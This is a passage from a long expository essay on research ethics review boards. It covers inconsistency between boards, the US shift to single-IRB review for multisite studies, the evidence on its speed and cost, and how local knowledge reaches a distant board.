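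A rule that every study of identifiable samples carries more than minimal risk would end the disagreement Goldenberg's team found, but it would also treat a study of blood groups like a search for genes linked to mental illness. The sentencing comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Judges need discretion to distinguish a desperate first offender from a professional burglar, but the 47 judges in the 1977 survey all read about the same burglar, so differences between offenders could not explain any disagreement in their sentences.

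Griffen Allen defends variation more directly in an essay for the Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics, *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* Allen argues that reasonable people disagree about risk, and that disagreement between boards gives the profession a chance to debate it. Allen's main example is a side effect that prevents strenuous exercise, which soldiers on active duty might consider much worse than elderly patients would. This is a good reason for a military hospital and a geriatric clinic to decide differently, but it does not help explain why two similar hospitals with similar patients should.

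Disagreement can also expose a danger that one board has missed, but only if the other boards hear about it. *Managing What You Can't Measure* (2020) describes boards that work in isolation and cannot learn from one another's reasoning. Allen likewise thinks the real fault is that boards keep their reasons private. A single board whose members argue could provide some of the same protection, and it would give all its participants the same answer.

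Review boards' extra demands can waste time, and they can also make a study less safe. In the Veterans Affairs study, twelve hospitals asked for changes that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012).

### Equal risk and equal protection

The main objection to tolerating disagreement between committees is that it can be unfair to the people in the study. If two children face the same risk in the same genetic study but only one has a say in taking part, it is hard to explain the difference to the other. Sunstein told UChicago News that in a fair system, what happens to people should not depend on the luck of who decides their case. Trace and Kolstoe accept that no algorithm can replace ethics review, but deny that this permits committees to be inconsistent in their opinions or in what they require of researchers.

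Someone who favours tolerance could reply that both children received adequate protection if both boards gave a reasonable answer. Many laws also differ between states, and few people think that unfair in itself. This reply has some force when the choice is between two good consent forms, but less when the decision changes what happens to somebody. State laws also have a justification that board decisions lack, because voters can remove the legislators who made them. A hospital's patients don't elect its board and may not share its views. Klitzman's interviewees claimed to speak for their communities but could not show that those communities wanted anything different.

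*Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) points out that sponsors and investigators waste effort trying to satisfy committees' conflicting demands, although it treats some variation as unavoidable when small groups decide ethical questions. Conflicting demands can also make results from different hospitals harder to compare. If one hospital obtains consent by telephone and another requires a relative to come in and sign, the two may enrol different kinds of patients.

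The fairness argument therefore shows that variation is not harmless, at least where the people and the risks are the same. But it does not establish which answer a board should give, since two hospitals could treat every participant equally by exposing them all to the same needless danger.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish noise from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A bank that refuses too many borrowers has a bias. It may approve the right number and still have noise, if it lends to some bad borrowers and turns away some good ones. The two contribute separately to the average squared error:

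average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a study's true risk is 7 on the ten-point scale. If ten boards all rate it 3, they agree, but each is 4 points too low and the average squared error is 16. If five boards rate it 5 and five rate it 9, the two sets of boards are 4 points apart, but each board is off by 2 points and the average squared error is 4. Someone who judged the boards by consistency alone would prefer the less accurate group.

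In ethics there is often no agreed true value to put into the formula. Some requirements do have an outside standard, such as the elements of consent that the regulations list, and a board can be clearly wrong about these even if many other boards agree with it. Where there is no such standard, numbers can make a decision look more certain than it is. Some tools for reviewing animal experiments score each harm and benefit and combine the scores into a verdict. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools* (2025) warns that such scores give a false impression of accuracy, and that consistent decisions may still be ethically unacceptable.

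The same problem affects attempts to help boards remember their past decisions. *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions* reports that a group based at the University of Pennsylvania has tested whether boards could summarise their decisions for later use, much as judges write opinions. Sunnybrook hospital in Toronto keeps a bank of past decisions for its own staff, and the University of Otago in New Zealand runs a public archive. Stark favours such collections because they widen the experience of boards that have settled into habits and help boards with high turnover remember what they decided.

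But when past decisions are searchable, mistaken ones are easier to repeat. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* (2020) sensibly recommends periodically reviewing whether past decisions were ethically justifiable, as well as using them to guide later boards.

### Sorting justified differences from unjustified ones

*Managing What You Can't Measure* holds that a board should decide similar questions consistently over time unless the facts of the protocol or new ethical arguments justify a change. A similar test works for two boards that disagree about one study. It applies only once both decisions meet the legal minimum, because no local reason excuses a consent form that omits something the law requires. The test is to imagine the boards swapping hospitals. The difference comes from the sites, and is justified, if each board would adopt the other's decision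 once it knew the new site and its patients, but it comes from the boards if each would keep its original decision.

A community's values can count as a fact about the site, but someone has to establish what they are. The Havasupai, a Native American people, objected when researchers used their blood samples for studies they said they had never agreed to. A board that reviews research with the Havasupai therefore has good reason to be stricter about stored samples, but strong feelings about genetics among a board's members would not alone justify the same strictness.

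| Difference | Would it follow the site? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A board asks for wider recruitment because the chosen hospital takes only privately paying patients and the study would most help poor mothers (Klitzman) | Yes | Justified |
| Five of 16 boards allow consent by telephone (Silverman and colleagues) | Only if, for example, relatives live far away | Justified where the board can show it |
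| Ten of 31 boards do not ask for children's assent (McWilliams and colleagues) | No, unless the children differed | Unjustified without such a reason |
| Three of 12 committees refuse opt-out consent for premature babies (Gale and colleagues) | No, the committees held different principles | Unjustified as local judgment |
| One board reverses itself on the same survey (Green and colleagues) | No, the site was the same | Unjustified without new facts or arguments |

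The trial in premature babies is the hardest of these cases. Neither side was careless, and a thoughtful person could agree with either. But whether parents must opt in should not depend on which committee receives the application, so the committees should debate the question in public and agree on a common policy. That policy could still be wrong, and a committee that thinks so should be able to publish its objections and ask for a change.

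Outsiders can rarely apply the test because boards seldom publish their reasons. The five boards that allowed consent by telephone may have known that many patients' families lived hours away, or their chairs may have been less strict. Outsiders can't tell which from a count of decisions, but they might be able to if each board published a sentence of explanation.

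## How one board reviews a study for many sites

When boards disagree for reasons unrelated to their hospitals or patients, one remedy is to let a single board decide for every site. US officials allowed this for decades before they began to require it in 2018. They hoped it would make research faster and more consistent, but the evidence that it is faster is mixed.

### From an option to a requirement

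The FDA has let hospitals in the same trial share a review, or accept another board's decision, since 1981, but hospitals were reluctant to do either (FDA, 2022). In 2001 the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that funds cancer research, set up a central board for its own large trials, and joining was voluntary. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* (Flynn, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board still worked more like "facilitated review" at that time, in which an outside board studies the protocol and shares its findings with each hospital's board, which then makes its own decision.

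Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 people at six institutions to find out why they seldom used central boards. Those with no experience of outside boards trusted them least, and accreditation alone did not reassure them. Because hospitals had little reason to gain that experience, the team urged NIH to make central review a condition of joining some of its research networks, as it had already done for NeuroNEXT, a network for neurology trials.

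In December 2014 NIH went much further and proposed a single board for nearly every multisite study it funds in the United States. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS, thought this premature. In its *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy* (2015), it pointed out that NIH had cited only one paper as evidence that a single board saves money. That paper was about the cancer institute's board, a permanent national body, but NIH was proposing that hospitals rely on each other's boards, which had never been set up to supervise distant sites. The committee wanted NIH to fund research on the advantages and drawbacks before requiring single boards, and meanwhile to offer extra money to studies that volunteered to use one.

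NIH completed its policy in June 2016 and put it into force on January 25, 2018. The Common Rule's own requirement applied from January 20, 2020. It requires any US institution engaged in a federally supported study with other institutions to rely on a single board for the part of the study done in the United States. The text appears in *Single IRB Exception Determinations*, a page from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees these rules.

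NIH's requirement applies when every site carries out the same protocol. The Common Rule's also covers projects in which the sites do different parts of the work, such as when one hospital enrols the patients, another scans them and a third analyses their blood.

The Common Rule's requirement has two exceptions. The first covers studies for which a law requires more than one review, including a law passed by a Native American tribe. The second lets a federal agency decide that a single board is unsuitable for a particular context. OHRP used this power in 2019 to exempt HHS-supported studies that a board had first approved before the new rule took effect, and again in 2020 for certain research during the Covid-19 emergency. OHRP has issued these exceptions only for whole classes of research, while NIH can also excuse an individual study.

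Most trials of new drugs and devices escape both requirements because companies pay for them. For devices, a single board was not even legal until December 2016, when Congress deleted a provision that required a local one. The same law told HHS to bring the FDA's rules into line with the Common Rule. In September 2022 the FDA proposed to require a single board for the multisite trials it regulates, with four exceptions:

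- studies where a law requires more than one review;
- studies of highly specialised products that only a few scattered experts understand;
- certain lower-risk studies of drugs already on the market;
- lower-risk studies of devices.

It also asked whether to exempt studies with five or fewer sites. Nearly four years later, in June 2026, HHS still described the FDA as "considering rulemaking". In December 2026, *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), from CTTI, a public-private partnership on clinical trials, called the requirement a "potential expansion". A company can still send its trial to a separate board at every hospital, but many hire one commercial board instead.

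### One trial at twenty hospitals

Suppose the kidney specialist's trial has an NIH grant and will run at twenty hospitals. NIH can name the single board, or the specialist's hospital can propose one for NIH to accept. Lead investigators often get this step wrong, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023). (This is a different Green from the one behind the Veterans Affairs survey.) The paper reports on a 2022 workshop for people who run or regulate review boards, where participants said many investigators had never heard of the requirement or assumed their own hospital's board would automatically do the job. These investigators learned otherwise just as the study was due to start.

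Not every board is equipped to review a study for many sites. OHRP's *Use of a Single Institutional Review Board for Cooperative Research*, draft guidance from July 2022, says that the board should be able to follow the study's progress at every site, keep track of many versions of the consent form, and find and apply each state's law. A board that has only reviewed research at its own institution may have no system for any of this.

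The other nineteen hospitals then sign reliance agreements. Groups of hospitals in particular states and regions used to write their own, and Cobb and colleagues describe how the growing number of these agreements became a problem. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* reports that the national SMART IRB agreement came into use in 2016, followed in 2018 by an online system that records which board each hospital has accepted for each study. By March 2023, more than 1,080 organisations had signed the agreement. The parties still have to settle who will report incidents to the government, who will inspect the sites, who will answer patients' complaints and who will be liable if something goes wrong.

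Each hospital also fills in a form about its patients, staff, state laws and usual treatments. Meanwhile, the board reviews the main protocol, normally together with the lead hospital's application. It uses the same criteria as a local board and can demand the same kinds of change, so the specialist might again have to add a blood test in the second week, this time at all twenty hospitals. The consent form usually has the same core text everywhere and a section for local details, such as whom to call and who pays if the trial injures a patient.

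The board then adds the remaining hospitals as they become ready, mainly checking whether anything about each hospital changes the decision it has already made. In the Trial Innovation Network, the median time to approve a main protocol and lead site ranged from 56 to about 78 days over five years. Each further site took 12 to 14 days on average once it had applied. The median time from a site's invitation to its application was much longer, at 147 days in 2018 and 95 days in 2021, so most of the wait at these sites came before the board had anything to review.

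Suppose the specialist wants to reduce the higher dose six months into the trial. With single review, one approval would cover every site. Local review would require twenty applications, and patients at a hospital with a slow board might stay on the old dose for weeks after everyone else had changed.

The single board also receives incident reports from every site. If one patient at each of six hospitals develops liver damage, it sees all six cases, while six local boards may each see only one and put it down to bad luck. The FDA expects this to help boards notice dangers. Using one board would also let government inspectors check the oversight of many sites in one visit. The safety benefit is smaller where the trial's organisers already collect injury reports from every site and have experts look for patterns.

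Mistakes by a researcher are harder to handle at a distance. If a doctor at the twelfth hospital enrols patients without proper consent, the single board can stop the trial there, but only the doctor's own hospital can discipline the doctor. The hospital may have to act on the findings of a board it doesn't know, without having seen all the evidence. Green and colleagues report that boards also define serious misconduct differently, so the same lapse can have very different consequences depending on which board oversees the study.

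### What each hospital still does

Under the Common Rule, each institution remains responsible for protecting the people in its part of a study, even when it accepts an outside board's review. A hospital can still refuse to take part or keep a particular investigator off the trial, but it can no longer approve the study on different terms.

Flynn and colleagues drew up a guide to dividing the work. Together with the tasks that the workshop participants described, it gives roughly this division:

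| The single board | Each hospital |
|---|---|
| Decides whether the study meets the federal criteria for approval | Decides whether to take part |
| Approves the consent forms | Trains the investigators and checks staff credentials |
| Collects information about each site | Checks that it has the nurses, pharmacy and equipment |
| Sends sites its decisions and minutes | Reviews privacy and conflicts of interest |
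| Warns sites about suspected breaches of the rules | Deals with its own investigators |
| | Runs other required reviews, such as biosafety and radiation safety |

Most hospitals had put the tasks in the right-hand column in the same office as the IRB for convenience, and over time people came to think of them all as ethics review. According to Flynn and colleagues, this confusion caused much of the resistance to central boards, because a hospital that let a central board decide seemed to be giving up control over conflicts of interest and staff training as well.

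Duplicate review now persists because of the same confusion. A hospital needs an application to know which studies are taking place on its premises, and the IRB's electronic form is often the only one it has. Participants at the 2022 workshop said most hospitals still ask for their own submission. Some only want a short administrative form, but others go through all the federal criteria again, which comes close to a full ethics review. A researcher may therefore complete two long applications. OHRP allows the second review, but it has no standing under the Common Rule.

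The workshop could not establish how common full duplication is. Its 63 invited guests work with single boards, they met for half a day, and nobody counted the hospitals that repeat the review. However, the guests thought full duplication was widespread, and they included many of the officials who would have to stop it.

### Why repeated review slows a study

Suppose a sound study goes to the boards of 43 hospitals, the number in the Veterans Affairs survey. Each board makes its decision independently and wrongly blocks a sound study 2% of the time, which would be an admirable record. The chance that all 43 approve it is:

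0.98⁴³ ≈ 0.42

The study therefore has a 58% chance of being blocked by at least one board, although each board is right 98% of the time. That chance would be about 18% with ten boards and about 87% with a hundred. A single board deciding for every site would block the study 2% of the time.

This calculation exaggerates the harm because a board that blocks a study usually removes only its own hospital, and the other 42 can go ahead. As with missed flaws, the average loss is the same under either arrangement, at 43 × 0.02 = 0.86 hospitals. The calculation also assumes that boards err independently. Boards that share the same training and worries tend to make the same mistakes, so unanimous approval would be more likely than 42%.

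Requests for changes cause more trouble than refusals, because they are more common and affect the other hospitals. If each board had a 5% chance of demanding a change to the shared protocol, such as a different age limit, the chance that none of the 43 would do so is about 11%. If one does, the organisers can either run a slightly different study at that hospital, which makes the results harder to combine, or change the protocol everywhere and send it back to the other 42 boards. Any of those boards may then ask for another change. The FDA gives this cycle of changes and repeat reviews as one of its main reasons for requiring a single board.

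Any step that needs approval at every site must also wait for the slowest board. If each board takes between 20 and 100 days, with every length equally likely, the average wait is 60 days, but the slowest of 43 boards will take about 98 days on average. Hospitals that get approval early can usually start enrolling patients, so the 98-day wait matters most when a study must begin everywhere at once or change its protocol at every site on the same day.

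Studies also need many approvals from outside the IRB, which a single board does not replace. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a trial at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities that each had to approve the protocol. The median time to approval fell from 255 days in the first phase of recruitment to 94 in the second, mainly because the organisers hired an experienced person to manage the paperwork. The facilities' research and development committees had caused most of the delay, while the IRBs added only two to four weeks. Replacing all the IRBs with one board would have saved much less time than hiring that person did. A single board might still have helped a little, since many of the other committees also wanted to see most of the IRB's papers.

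### Whether one board is faster

The most direct American comparison found almost no difference in approval time between single and local boards. *A comparison of institutional review board models and study efficiency* (Kohlmann, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 sites in ECHO, a long-running study of how children's surroundings affect their health. Each site had chosen either a single board or its own. The median time from application to approval was 19 days with a single board and 20 with a local one.

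The median time from receiving the study's paperwork to enrolling the first child was 191 days with a single board and 243 with a local one. The times varied so much that this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The middle half of the sites took between 137 and 233 days with a single board, and between 16 and 309 days with a local one. A single board may therefore make the timetable more predictable without making it much shorter, which organisers who have to hire staff for a fixed date would value.

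The sites chose for themselves which kind of board to use, which weakens the comparison. They had good reason to keep a quick local board and leave a slow one. If many sites chose on that basis, the local boards in the comparison were faster than average and the result understates what a single board can do. ECHO also only observes children, and a trial of a risky drug would give boards more to argue about. Kohlmann and colleagues measured days, not the hours that staff spent on each application.

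In an earlier study of the SMART IRB agreement, approval was faster with a single board, taking 81 days compared with 121 under local review. But only one site had kept local review, and the time might have been quite different at another site.

The cancer institute's central board has the most impressive result. According to the evaluation that the FDA cites, when a major protocol change temporarily closed a trial, sites that used the central board reopened in less than 48 hours on average, while sites with local boards took 40.5 days. Patients waiting to join a cancer trial would notice a difference of more than five weeks. Single review should be faster in this situation because the reliance agreements and site forms are already in place when an amendment arrives. The sites had joined the central board voluntarily, so they may have been better organised than the others, but that is unlikely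 to account for so large a gap.

SACHRP complained in 2015 that the same board had delayed studies by repeatedly asking investigators to reformat documents, repair hyperlinks and change margins. The board also left hospitals unsure how to fit in their own reviews of radiation safety, which can change what the consent form has to tell patients.

European evidence seems to point the other way. CENTER-TBI was an observational study of head injuries that used one protocol across Europe. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed its applications at 66 centres in 18 countries. No committee rejected the study. Centres in countries with central review waited a median of 138 days for all the approvals they needed, compared with 50 days in countries with local review.

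But "central review" meant three different things in these countries:

| Arrangement | Countries | Centres with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local approval only | Austria, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Serbia, Spain, Switzerland | 10 | 50 |
| One national approval | Denmark, Finland, France, Norway, Sweden | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then a brief local check | Netherlands, United Kingdom | 15 | 104 |
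| Central approval, then full local review at the other centres | Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy | 17 | 189 |

The slowest countries had added a central review and kept most of the local ones. An American hospital does much the same when it accepts a single board's review and then reviews the whole protocol again. The European result is therefore a warning about how to centralise, and weaker evidence on whether to do it.

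Extra local review does not explain the whole gap. Even the five countries with one national approval took about twice as long as those with local review. Central committees also asked for another round of answers or changes more often, at 73% of centres compared with 20% under local review. They may have examined the study more carefully or just been fussier, and we can't tell which from the timings.

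The comparison also rests on very few decisions. Sixteen centres each relied on a single national approval, but only five national decisions covered them all, and seven of the centres were in France. France also classified the study as interventional, while most countries called it observational. Among the centres that used local approval, those in Romania and Serbia each got it in one day. Differences like these between countries could produce a large gap even if central and local committees worked at the same speed.

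None of these comparisons measured whether participants were safer. Together, they suggest that a single board saves a lot of time on later amendments but little on the first approval, and that adding one while keeping the local reviews makes the process slower.

### What it costs

The FDA estimated in 2022 that its proposal would cost between $30 million and $134 million a year and produce a net saving of between $87 million and $882 million a year. The highest estimate of the saving is about ten times the lowest, so its size is very uncertain. The estimate also depends on hospitals giving up duplicate reviews.

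Suppose a local review takes 20 hours of staff time at each hospital, while a single review takes 40 hours for the protocol, plus 10 hours per hospital for the reliance agreement and site form.

| Hospitals | Local review | Single review | Single review, with 10 hours of repeated review at each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 hours | 60 hours | 80 hours |
| 4 | 80 hours | 80 hours | 120 hours |
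| 20 | 400 hours | 240 hours | 440 hours |

With two hospitals, single review takes longer than local review. They take the same time with four hospitals, and with twenty, single review saves 160 hours. But if every hospital also spends ten hours reviewing the protocol again, single review takes 40 hours more than local review for any number of hospitals. These figures are invented, but the pattern would be similar whenever the single board needs extra time to set up and has to make it up with time saved at each site.

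This is why many people who support single boards want small studies left out. The FDA's question about five sites came from a recommendation by an advisory committee to its parent health department. Participants in the 2022 workshop also wanted more freedom for low-risk research. Most institutions take less than two weeks to approve a study that needs only expedited review, and two hospitals can easily spend longer than that arranging for one to rely on the other's review.

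Using a single board also shifts work to the lead investigator's team, which now carries messages between the board and every other site. This job barely existed when each hospital dealt with its own board. Green and colleagues report that many teams have neither the money nor the training for it, and submit poor applications that go back and forth several times. The workshop suggested that institutions employ specialists to do this for many studies, because a team that runs one multisite trial every few years will have forgotten the procedure by the next. The trial at 48 Veterans Affairs facilities gives this suggestion some support.

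SACHRP warned in 2015 that both the reviewing hospital and the hospitals relying on it would need money. If NIH paid for the extra work out of existing grants, less would be left for research. This objection still matters even if single review saves money overall, because the hospital that saves 20 hours may not be the one that has to spend the extra 40.

### Britain's single opinion

Britain's ethics review is a national service, so its hospitals do not have to agree to accept an outside committee for each study. In CENTER-TBI, the British application went to a committee with no connection to the hospital that submitted it. All nine British centres, including the applicant, then made their own checks, mainly to see whether they could carry out the study.

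Those checks could still take a long time. One British centre waited 535 days for its approvals, the longest wait of any centre in the European study. A national ethics opinion settles whether a study is acceptable, but a busy hospital may still struggle to find a nurse to run it.

Shared procedures are probably Britain's greater advantage. Each American board has its own forms, computer system and rules about which incidents to report, so a hospital that relies on ten boards has to learn ten sets of them. A committee within SMART IRB has recommended common practices, but Green and colleagues found institutions reluctant to adopt them. American hospitals have many owners, and no owner can impose its forms on the rest. Even common ownership may not be enough. SACHRP had heard that the Veterans Affairs department, which owns all its hospitals, struggled to build computer systems to track studies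 across them when it set up a central board.

Edwards and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the British system: a single opinion may hide inconsistency instead of curing it. Gale's trial in premature babies shows how. Nine of the twelve committees allowed it and three refused. If each committee had been deciding for its own hospital, nine hospitals would have run the trial, three would not, and anyone could have seen the split. If one of the twelve, picked at random, had decided for everyone, there would have been a three in four chance that every hospital could run the trial and a one in four chance that none could. Either way, the public would have seen only one answer, even though the committees disagreed just as much.

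Supporters of a single opinion can reply that it at least treats everyone in the same study alike. With separate reviews, parents at one hospital might have to opt in while parents at another have to opt out. A single opinion also makes the results easier to combine. Separate reviews expose a disagreement only if somebody compares them.

The best reply is that a national service can look for hidden inconsistency deliberately. England's Health Research Authority already does this by having several committees review the same application. These exercises take far less work than having every committee review every study, and they can reveal much the same disagreements. The results so far support Edwards and colleagues on the facts, because committees still disagreed about the herbal trial and the sleep boxes even though England already had single opinions. But the authority knows about the problem,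 so it can write guidance on the questions that divide its committees and repeat the exercise to see whether the guidance worked.

The Common Rule does not require American boards to take part in anything similar. As single review spreads, fewer researchers will be able to compare decisions from dozens of boards. If US officials want to know whether the outcome of a review depends on which board a study's organisers picked, they will have to send the same protocols to several boards themselves.

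## Local knowledge and how it reaches a distant board

A single board often approves research at hospitals that none of its members has visited. People who work at those hospitals know things that the protocol leaves out, such as how far patients have to travel and which doctors are too busy to run another trial. Opponents of single review fear that a distant board will approve bad research because nobody told it about these local conditions. Supporters reply that a board can ask about them, and that local boards made little use of what they knew.

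### What local people know

*Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies* (Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 103 chairs, members, managers and staff at 20 boards that review for many sites. Some of the best examples of local knowledge concern language and culture. In one area, many people spoke only Navajo. Translators cost money, so researchers may leave such people out unless somebody objects. One drug trial required a high-fat diet that excluded fish, but many local participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays.

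In the San Francisco Bay Area, $100 may be modest compensation for someone's time, but at a site in Mississippi it may persuade a poor person to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. An extra clinic visit may require a subway ride in New York but a 90-minute drive in a rural area.

Local staff may also know that an investigator already runs 20 studies, or that the hospital pharmacy doesn't stock a drug the trial needs. One university chair spoke of a "turkey list" of researchers who were well-meaning but clueless or always looking for shortcuts. Much of this knowledge could go on a form, but some consists of impressions people pick up by working at the institution.

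| Subject | What a form can record | What people learn by being there |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Who counts as a child, limits on the use of fetal tissue | How the hospital's lawyers read an unclear rule |
| Language and culture | Languages spoken, religious rules on food | Whether patients trust the hospital |
| Money and distance | Local wages, travel times | Whether people are joining mainly for the payment |
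| The investigator | Training, number of current studies, formal findings of misconduct | Corner-cutting that nobody has reported |
| Staff and equipment | Pharmacy hours, scanners, usual treatments | Whether the nurse on the rota is really free to help |

The board may never learn even a simple local fact, because the fact matters only in combination with some detail of the protocol. Most trials give nobody a reason to ask what patients eat on Fridays. In the high-fat diet trial, somebody had to connect the menu, which the board had, with what the local staff knew about the patients.

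### How a hospital tells the board

According to Klitzman and colleagues, the form that SMART IRB suggested had only three questions about local matters: whether the board needed to consider any state laws, whether the local population had community or cultural differences that mattered, and whether 18 was the age of majority.

A hospital could truthfully tell a distant board that the age of majority is 18 and still leave it with the wrong idea of who needs a parent's permission. State laws often let younger people consent to certain kinds of care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections. AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programmes, tells institutions to find out who is old enough to consent to the particular treatments in a study.

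Many boards therefore ask for more local information. In the Trial Innovation Network, each hospital fills in a profile once, covering its state's laws, its population and the wording it requires in consent forms. For each study, the hospital's research office then reports on usual treatments, staff training, conflicts of interest and other safety reviews. The investigator separately explains how recruitment or consent at the site will differ from the protocol.

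The network's boards still missed that usual care often differed between hospitals. This was important because several of their studies compared a new treatment with usual care. Johnson and colleagues write that the protocols generally didn't mention these differences, so the boards frequently found out about them "haphazardly" while dealing with hospital staff.

Such differences can change how risky a study is. Suppose a new treatment causes serious side effects in 6% of patients. Usual care causes them in 5% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B, because the doctors prefer different drugs. Compared with usual care, the new treatment adds 1 percentage point of risk at A and 4 at B. A consent form that gave the average, 2.5 points, would overstate the added risk at A and understate it at B.

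At a 2020 HHS workshop, the NIH official Jonathan Green asked how boards could know other hospitals' usual care when they struggled to know their own. Green wanted boards to require data on usual care from every site. The network's boards have since added study-specific questions. Johnson and colleagues also want investigators to describe local differences in the protocol, so that the board can consider them at the start instead of discovering them one hospital at a time.

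State law is easier to handle, because somebody can look it up. Emily Chi Fogler, a lawyer, described three arrangements to the workshop. The board can research each state's law itself, which suits a large commercial board but leaves the hospital at risk if the board makes a mistake. The hospital can send a representative to help the board, which is safer but takes more effort. Or the hospital can work out what the law requires and leave the board to apply it, which Fogler thought carried a moderate risk.

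### What single boards ask for and what they miss

Many of the people Klitzman and colleagues interviewed thought critics exaggerated the importance of local knowledge. "Everybody has the same Starbucks," one chair said. Others thought it mattered but was easy to get. Many federal and university boards had liaisons at their sites, and one staff member looked up clinics on online maps. Another board asked whether an area had many Spanish speakers even if the hospital hadn't raised the subject.

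However, some hospitals commented regularly, while others hardly ever did. A blank answer may mean that somebody checked and found nothing unusual, or signed the form without reading the protocol. The board can't tell which unless it follows up, which takes a lot of time in a study with many sites.

Boards also had trouble learning about researchers. Some relied on the trial's sponsor to vet them, but a sponsor may care less than a board about whether an investigator has followed ethics rules. Boards also struggled to find out whether researchers had already asked too much of a community by running one study after another there.

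The team proposed a longer list of questions, including ones about the local cost of living, the distance to emergency rooms and how many other studies the investigator is running. They also proposed asking about concerns with a researcher that nobody has formally documented. This may be the most useful question on the list, but it is probably also the least likely to get a frank answer. A hospital that writes down an unproven suspicion may later have to defend it to the researcher's lawyer. Flynn and colleagues had already found that some institutions did not want local information, such as investigators' conflicts of interest, to become public.

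People may say more on the telephone. The chair of one commercial board said that someone at a medical centre might ring to ask whether the board had a certain doctor's study, then add, "Watch out for this guy!" The board gets that warning only if someone at the centre knows whom to call.

These interviews probably give too favourable a picture. Only 20 of the 49 boards the team approached took part, including seven of the 30 commercial ones. The four largest commercial boards were not among them. The interviewees were also judging their own work, and nobody visited the sites to see what the boards had missed.

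Hospitals often spend their effort on the consent form. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*, which draws on a trial at 18 children's hospitals, explains that when policies differ, drafting a few sentences can require a long exchange of requests and legal reviews. Some single boards have become less willing to negotiate. Kelley O'Donoghue of the University of Rochester told the HHS workshop that boards had told the university to accept their standard wording on compensation for injuries or stay out of the study.

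Under Boston Children's Hospital's *Relying Site Consent Form Changes* (2024), a hospital that has already approved its consent form can change the content only if a law or its own policy requires the change, and it must send proof. This should stop changes based only on someone's taste in wording. But a hospital can send a copy of a statute much more easily than it can prove that local patients keep misunderstanding a sentence.

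### The case for a board on the spot

Dove (2019), in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, quotes Surgeon General William Stewart's 1967 statement of the official case for local review. Stewart expected local groups to have a closer rapport with their communities and to better understand what privacy meant to the people there. The national commission of the 1970s added that local boards would know the actual conditions of the research and could work closely with investigators.

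The argument is most convincing when a distant board would have had no reason to ask the right question. In Klitzman's earlier interviews, for example, one local board wanted a study of parenting skills to recruit poor mothers. The study met almost every requirement on paper, and the board objected only because it knew that the chosen hospital turned such mothers away. It urged the researchers to advertise the study at the clinics these mothers used, but believed that it could not insist on a particular hospital. The interview does not record whether the researchers agreed.

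Local boards also act on what they know about researchers. One director told Klitzman and colleagues that after trouble with a particular investigator, the board might review that person's next study more often or ask for outside monitoring. A distant board that saw only the investigator's training certificates would have no reason to do the same.

Informal conversations with a local board can help prevent problems. One local chair told Klitzman that colleagues often asked to enrol patients who narrowly missed a trial's entry requirements, for instance because a scan was four weeks and three days old when the limit was four weeks. The chair refused and, after several such requests from the same researcher, told them to rewrite the rule. One late scan might hurt nobody, but repeated exceptions would make the published description of the study false. A researcher may be less likely to ask a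 distant board before making an exception.

A drug trial from the early 2000s shows how a distant board can miss serious problems. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor testing the antibiotic Ketek for the drug company Aventis, enrolled 407 patients, more than any other investigator in the study. In February 2002 Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for a company monitoring the trial, visited the site. After two days, she feared for the patients' safety and called Copernicus, the commercial board overseeing the study, according to a congressional hearing statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*.

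The blood samples varied so little that staff appeared to have split one person's blood between several supposed patients. Applied Clinical Trials' *Research Investigator Conduct Under Scrutiny* reports that Cisneros said that nothing happened after the call, while the board's chair said the message never arrived. According to BioWorld, Bart Stupak, who chaired the House subcommittee that investigated, said Copernicus had received reports of fraud and let the study continue without examining them. FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee* reports that the doctor had enrolled patients on days when the office was closed and was later sentenced to 57 months in prison for fraud.

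A two-day site visit uncovered fraud that the paperwork had not shown. But the case only partly supports local boards, because a doctor's office would probably not have its own board, and a hospital board that never visited the site might also have missed the fraud. Whoever reviews a study, somebody has to visit the site, and the board has to act on what the visitor finds.

### Do local boards use what they know?

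Dove calls the loss of local context a "red herring". Communities may well differ, but that alone does not justify a board in every hospital. Local boards would be justified only if they knew about the difference and understood it better than another board could, if the difference were a good reason to change the study, and if a single board could not learn about it some other way.

Few of the usual examples meet all these conditions. A single board can ask about languages, wages and driving times. It could also have learned about the private hospital by asking whom each site treats and whom the research would help. A researcher's unreported habits are a better example, because colleagues may know about them but refuse to write them down.

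Local boards also may not know their communities well. Stephen Thomas, who studies health equity at the University of Maryland, recalled at the HHS workshop that the community's representative was sometimes the wife of the head of surgery. Many medical centres have also grown into networks of hospitals and clinics spread over a wide area. A board at the main campus may know as little about a clinic two hours away as a board in another state does. Klitzman and colleagues therefore want single boards to ask about each place where patients will join a study, as well as about the institution that runs it.

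Even when local boards have the knowledge, they seem to change little besides wording. In the Veterans Affairs survey, only 12% of hospitals required any change of procedure. Linda Parreco told the workshop that the National Cancer Institute's central board once let hospitals alter its consent forms fairly freely, but a staff audit found that most of the changes had not been necessary. A chair who compared local review to a jury of one's peers also told Klitzman that the institutions in the chair's research consortium argued about wording and rarely about risks and benefits.

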